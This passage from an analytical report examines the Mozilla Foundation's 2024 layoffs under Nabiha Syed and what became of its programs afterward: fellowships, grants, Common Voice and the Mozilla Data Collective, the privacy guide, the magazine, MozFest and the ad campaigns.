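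The bleakest financial explanation for the cuts, from the technology analyst Rob Enderle, is difficult to accept. He told SiliconANGLE that Mozilla was "living on Google's generosity", that the cuts would help it survive for longer, and that it would probably have to shut down unless it found new revenue. He was right about the dependence on Google. But the royalties and other program income that reached the Foundation rose in 2024, and a group with $1.4 billion in reserves doesn't need to dismiss about 35 charity workers to survive.

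Money and strategy probably explain different parts of the decision. The budget gap gave Syed a good reason to cut jobs instead of moving people to new work, although it was not an emergency. Mozilla could have covered the gap from its reserves for years, so the cuts reflected a choice about how fast to spend them. The gap alone would have justified trimming every team a little. Closing two whole divisions required a judgment about which work mattered, so Mozilla's explanation that it wanted to focus its work is credible on that point.

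### Was it Syed's decision?

Surman dates Mozilla's transformation to 2022, and Muhlheim and Plohman described the group as "two years into a reinvention". By these accounts, Syed carried out a change already well under way when she arrived. Surman had already set her priorities in Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era*.

But the change that began in 2022 added a venture fund, an AI company and new executives, and the Foundation's programs were growing at the same time. In the 2022 filing, the heads of the two divisions, Boyd and J. Bob Alotta, were vice presidents. A year later both were senior vice presidents, and their pay had risen by 21% and 33%. Organisations don't usually promote the heads of divisions they are planning to close. As late as May 2024, the Foundation was announcing a rapid expansion of its campaigning. Mozilla's clearest written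 argument for moving away from work on the risks of technology appeared in its June 2025 strategy, more than six months after the divisions closed.

Syed, then, probably decided to close the divisions and chose the timing. Muhlheim and Plohman also credit the Foundation under her with "a new strategy for the future", separate from the group's. She may have had longer to prepare than the July start date in Surman's announcement suggests, because the tax filing for 2024 lists her as executive director from April, though that date may only reflect when she was hired.

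However, her choices were limited by the budget gap she inherited from Surman and by his instruction to concentrate on AI. The board's program committee had to approve her budget, so it must at least have accepted a cut of this size. Surman was on that committee as of 2025, and by February of that year he was defending the cuts to the press.

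## What happened to the Foundation's AI work after the cuts

After the cuts, Mozilla's spokesman said that the Foundation was rethinking its advocacy, not abandoning it. The Foundation's actions over the next two years only partly support this. It kept its fellowships and put more money into data for AI, but it closed its consumer privacy guide, and its new structure has no campaigns team.

| Work under way in 2023 and 2024 | What happened to it | When |
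|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | Continued, with about ten places a year | 2025 and 2026 groups; applications open for 2027–2028 |
| Common Voice | Continued, but downloads moved to Mozilla Data Collective | October 2025 |
| Data governance grants | Ended; Mozilla Data Collective took up the theme | Probably by early 2025 |
| Grants for AI auditing and transparency tools | Ended in their old form; fellowships and an incubator now fund some of this work | Probably by early 2025 |
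| Privacy Not Included, the consumer guide | Closed; a magazine runs fewer reviews | August 2026 |
| Computing education grants | Unclear | |
| Research on YouTube and other platforms | Unclear | |
| Campaigning on AI law | Unclear | |

### Fellowships and grants

The fellowships changed least. Each fellow receives funding to work for about a year on a project, such as software, research or art. Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* lists eleven fellows for 2025, most of them in Africa and Latin America and only one in the United States.

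For 2026 the Foundation offered up to ten fellowships. Embedded fellows get $100,000 and work on a problem their host organisation has picked, while independent fellows get $125,000 and choose their own. One host, the Brazilian group Instituto Fogo Cruzado, wanted help to extend its tracking of police violence from 4 state capitals to 27. Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* suggested six topics, including auditing AI systems, so a year's group might include several AI auditors or none. The Foundation has since advertised ten more places for 2027–2028, according to Opportunities For Africans' *The Mozilla Foundation's Fellowship 2027/2028 for innovators worldwide ($125,000 in funding)* (2026).

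The Ford Foundation's *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program* records a $3 million grant from August 2025 to July 2028. That averages $1 million a year, compared with at most $1.25 million in awards for ten fellows.

Other grants fared worse. The German edition of the Foundation's funding page, Mozilla Foundation's *Was wir finanzieren*, lists these among its past programs:

- the Data Futures Lab, which funded alternatives to the way companies collect and use data
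- the Mozilla Technology Fund, which backed open-source tools for making AI more transparent and accountable
- the Creative Media Awards, for art about technology
- a program for internet projects in East and Southern Africa

The page also includes the 2025 fellows' predictions for that year, so these programs had probably ended by early 2025. Some may have run their course rather than closed because of the layoffs. In May 2025 the Mozilla Foundation said it was "designing the next era of technical grantmaking".

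As a result, the Foundation launched an incubator that November to help projects grow from prototypes into something self-sustaining. The first group worked on access to data and transparency, including AI accountability, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025). A further $1 million was to go to ten projects on AI and democracy, and the Foundation made "algorithmic accountability" one of its priorities for that money.

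The Foundation's grantmaking has probably shrunk. The 2026 fellowships and democracy awards total at most $2.25 million, compared with about $6 million of grants in 2023, though this comparison leaves out whatever the Foundation gave to the incubator's first group and to artists. In AI auditing, it now mostly funds other people's work. It is unclear whether any of Global Programs' own research on AI transparency continued.

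### From Common Voice to Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recorded by volunteers, did better than most of the Foundation's AI projects. By late 2025 it had more than 30,000 hours of recordings in 300 languages. Developers had used it to detect fake audio and to build a chatbot that explains land rights to women in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Mozilla told contributors that it had enlarged the team to build a sister platform.

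That platform, Mozilla Data Collective, launched on 6 November 2025. It grew out of both Common Voice and the Data Futures Lab, according to Mozilla Data Collective's website. Common Voice gives its recordings away under a public-domain licence called CC0, so the largest AI companies can use them as freely as a village school can. Some communities want more say than that. The new platform works as follows:

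1. An organisation uploads a dataset with a datasheet that explains its intended uses and how to credit the source.
2. It picks a standard open licence or writes its own terms. It might allow only research, only projects in its own region, or any commercial use except by a tech giant.
3. Developers open an account and accept the terms before downloading. In May 2026 the platform began testing a feature that lets owners approve each request individually.
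4. If the owner charges a fee, it keeps all of it, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%. A $1,000 dataset would cost $1,050.

The fourth step came late. In *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation announced at the launch that communities could sell their datasets, but six months later it was still promising to introduce payments "soon" (Mozilla Foundation, 2026).

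Enforcement is a harder problem. The Foundation listed watermarks, tags that identify individual users and legal remedies among its safeguards, and said contributors would have full control over how their data is used. But EM Lewis-Jong, the platform's founder, acknowledged in Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) that the means to enforce custom licences don't exist yet. Approving each download helps an owner choose whom to trust, but it doesn't help much once somebody has trained a model on the data. There is no realistic way to remove the data from the model, which Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* gives as a reason for building the platform.

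Common Voice's licence has stayed the same but access to its datasets has changed, although the same piece describes the project as continuing "unchanged". Since October 2025 developers have had to download the datasets through Mozilla Data Collective, with an account and new terms of service, according to a notice Mozilla posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This makes the data slightly harder to use, when the project's purpose was to make speech data as easy as possible to use.

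The platform is nevertheless the most substantial thing the Foundation has built under Syed. By May 2026, more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets there, about twice the number at launch. The Foundation had committed up to $10 million, enough to pay for eight years of fellowships at the 2026 rate, and had already spent half of it. That month the project became a separate British company, so the Foundation no longer runs its largest new AI program.

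Mozilla Data Collective is meant to supply data, which fits the call for community-driven datasets in Syed's first brief. It could also make it normal for some companies to ask permission and pay for data. But it can only influence companies that choose to use it, and those content to scrape the web for free have little reason to do so.

### The privacy guide and the unanswered questions

Privacy Not Included reviewed consumer products for privacy and let shoppers sort them by how "creepy" they were. When the Foundation launched a magazine, Nothing Personal, in October 2025, it promised to relaunch its privacy reviews there. The first issue compared WhatsApp, iMessage and Signal.

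The old guide closed on 11 August 2026, according to *Privacy Guides* forum users in *Mozilla's "Privacy Not Included" has sunsetted*. They complained that the magazine had no comparable index of products. One suspected that companies had complained, and another guessed that few people visited the site, but neither had evidence. A third pointed out that the guide had long been stagnant, which makes gradual decline a more likely explanation than corporate pressure.

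Still, the guide had put some pressure on companies, because shoppers could look up a product and buy a less intrusive one. Even with good reviews, a magazine that covers a few products at a time is much less useful for that.

It is unclear whether three other kinds of work continued. The Foundation has an education team, but its funding page doesn't list the university computing grants under current or past programs. The division that ran the YouTube campaign and campaigned on AI law is gone, though others could have continued that work.

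### The new teams and the place of public policy

In 2023 the Foundation had two program divisions and an operations team. Mozilla's wiki gave this structure in 2025:

| Team | Head | Main areas |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Executive Director | Nabiha Syed | Planning, grantmaking, education |
| Strategic Operations | Angela Plohman | Finance, technology, staff, legal |
| Strategic Communications | Dayo Lamolo | Communications, marketing, editorial |
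| Development | Danielle Jensen | Fundraising, mobilization |
| Community | Kyle Baptista | Mozilla Festival |
| Imagination and Strategic Growth | Ziyaad Bhorat | Creative Futures, an arts and technology program |

Much of the old Global Programs division is still recognisable here. Grantmaking and education report directly to Syed, and by July 2026 Bhorat was running the fellowships, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Leadership Team*. Global Advocacy has no obvious successor. The closest match is "mobilization", which could include petitions but belongs to the fundraising team. A team that has to raise money will naturally judge a petition partly by how many donors it brings in.

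The chart also omits government policy, but not because of the layoffs. Linda Griffin was already Mozilla's global head of public policy in May 2024, with support from Surman, and Syed did not take on her work. Closing the advocacy division therefore didn't end Mozilla's policy work, which is one reason outsiders could get such different impressions of what had ended.

Mozilla also still does traditional advocacy, in which it criticises a company by name, publishes evidence and follows up. In 2026 it released *Over The Edge 2.0*, a report by outside experts on deceptive design. A hundred days later, Mozilla complained in a post that Microsoft still steered users of Windows and Copilot, its AI assistant, to its Edge browser "everywhere the law lets it". But Edge competes with Firefox, so Mozilla has a commercial reason to care, which it didn't have with YouTube.

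Syed herself has some contact with government. In December 2025, Mozilla announced that it was joining California's Innovation Council "to help shape AI that works for people" and tagged her in the post (Mozilla, 2025). A seat on the council gives her a chance to advise officials, though this is different from campaigning for a particular law.

### Syed's strategy

Syed published her own strategy in a letter on 5 August 2025, nine months after the layoffs. Mozilla Foundation's *Press Center* summarises its commitments as community-led data infrastructure, wider access to technology education, and building momentum through events and storytelling. The summary includes neither new laws nor changes at particular companies.

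Syed began working with the design firm Pentagram on a new visual identity in January 2025, and the Foundation was "developing the organisation's strategy at the same time", she said in Creative Boom's *Nabiha Syed on how Mozilla Foundation's rebrand signals a spirit*. So the Foundation closed its two divisions before it had finished working out what would replace them, which is awkward for Mozilla's account of the cuts. Syed may well have known by October 2024 which work she wanted to stop without yet knowing what to do instead.

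The rebrand was meant to distinguish the Foundation from the browser company. Syed asked for a design that evoked textiles woven from many strands, and the designers produced bright colours and shapes that can be rearranged. She said the point was to remind people that technology exists "to uplift and serve humans". A new logo doesn't do much for AI, though it can make a charity easier to recognise and perhaps easier to donate to.

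### The magazine, the festival and the posters

Nothing Personal is a more serious attempt to change public opinion. Bourree Lam, formerly of The Atlantic and the Wall Street Journal, edits it for readers from their teens to their early forties. It publishes a long feature each month, privacy reviews, and a satirical advice column produced with help from The Onion. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2025), the magazine doesn't depend on advertising or subscriptions, so it can criticise technology companies without the risk of losing their business.

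The Foundation also runs a series of artist assemblies called Imaginative Intelligences. Computer Says Maybe's podcast episode *Unlearning in the AI Era w/ Nabiha Syed at Mozilla Foundation* lists the series alongside the magazine. Syed said in the interview that "restraint is a design principle too".

The Mozilla Festival continued through all this. The Foundation held the fifteenth in Barcelona in November 2025, with participants from 79 countries, according to Mozilla's report for that year. It returned to Barcelona in 2026 with the theme "Wilding", about loosening rigid systems so that communities and technologies can evolve together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sent four people (Collings, York and colleagues, 2026, *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*). The festival's main value is that it lets such people meet. Some of them lobby and sue, so the festival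 may indirectly help to change laws and companies, but its effect would be very hard to measure.

In September 2026 the Foundation put up posters around New York that mocked Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos and contrasted them with its own fellows. One made fun of Meta's camera glasses, which some wearers had used to harass strangers. Another featured Rose Njeri Tunguru, a fellow who is building a way for Kenyans to check election results independently. The Foundation placed some near the United Nations during its General Assembly and others in neighbourhoods where technology workers live, and hired influencers to make videos there.

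In The News International's *Mozilla calls out Zuckerberg, Musk in new NYC ad campaign* (2026), Bhorat said he wanted to puncture the "mythology" that there is only one way to innovate in technology. That goal concerns public opinion, although the posters look like a campaign against companies, and it could be met even if Meta left its glasses unchanged. The company's plan to delete covert footage of harassment can't be credited to the posters, because the head of Instagram had already announced it in July.

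### Culture and pressure

Syed defends this approach by arguing that people need to picture a better future before they can demand or build one. In Mozilla Foundation's *Co-creating good tech*, she says the Foundation's responsibility is "to imagine what the best case scenario actually looks like" for AI and whatever follows it. The data platform, the incubator and the fellowships are meant to give communities the means to build it.

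A funny magazine and rude posters might reach people who would never read a report on algorithmic transparency, and draw on the public worry about big platforms that Mozilla was failing to use, according to the 2018 evaluation. The 2020 paper on trustworthy AI also included a role for artists, journalists and new ways to govern data, and Syed is backing all three.

However, the same paper also relied on regulation and on people who hold companies to account, and the new programs do less to support either. This is the strongest reason to worry about the programs, because it comes from Mozilla's own theory of how AI would improve. A company can ignore a magazine more easily than it can ignore evidence from thousands of its own users that regulators have also seen.

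The worry is more serious because Mozilla could have afforded a small campaigns team as well as everything Syed has built. Mozilla's *What we’re building* names Mozilla Data Collective and other public interest AI projects as the Foundation's focus for 2026. The Mozilla group as a whole planned to spend about $650 million that year, roughly a fifth of it on expanding into trustworthy and open source AI. Ten fellows would cost about 1% of that AI spending.

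The fellows are the best answer to the objection. Ford describes its grant as support for technologists in civil society who advocate for "an equitable and open internet", and the Foundation invites fellows who audit AI to work on policy as well as tools. Some will probably put real pressure on governments and companies. But they work on separate projects in different countries, usually for a year, and the independent ones choose their own subjects. The Foundation can't easily focus them all on one company, as its advocacy division focused its volunteers on YouTube.
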